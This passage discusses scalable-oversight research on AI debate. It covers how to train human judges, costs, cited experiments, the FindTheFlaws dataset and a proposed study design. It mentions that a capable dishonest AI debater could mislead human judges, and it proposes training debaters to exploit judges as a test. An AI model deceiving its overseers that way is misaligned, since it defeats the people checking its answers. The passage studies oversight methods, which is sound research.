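If a course for debate judges worked as well as the average course in lie detection or critical thinking, it would add four or five points. Weighted voting adds about as much but costs three times as much for every question, while a course costs only one fee per judge, plus refreshers. Training therefore makes most sense for people who will judge many debates, and developers would do better to improve the debaters and the rules when people will judge only one or two.

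The gain from better debaters is also limited. Kenton and colleagues, citing *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), report that in experiments with AI judges, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. As AI systems improve, AI critics will probably meet that condition more often when the judge is human, but a more capable dishonest debater will also be better at misleading the judge.

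Good practice material already exists. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of correct and flawed solutions to hard problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. For many of the flawed solutions, experts marked where the error occurs or described it. The researchers built the collection to test methods of supervising AI, but it would also suit explanatory feedback. A judge could decide whether a solution is sound, identify the faulty step and then read the expert's explanation. Asking for the faulty step matters because a judge who rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason is right only by luck and may misjudge later ones.

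Researchers could test such a course by randomly assigning people to it or to an equally long course on something else. If everyone then judged ten debates, each group would need about 200 people for a good chance of detecting a four-point gain. At Rahman's pace of 11 minutes per debate, judging would take each person just under two hours.

The researchers would then train one set of debaters to win over the trained judges and another to win over the untrained ones. This would take far more verdicts than people could give, so the researchers would probably need AI models that predict how each group would decide. Finally, new people from each group would judge the debaters that had adapted to their group. If the trained judges still did better, the course would have taught them something that debaters couldn't easily get around. If they no longer did better, the researchers could read the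 winning arguments to see which errors the next course should cover.
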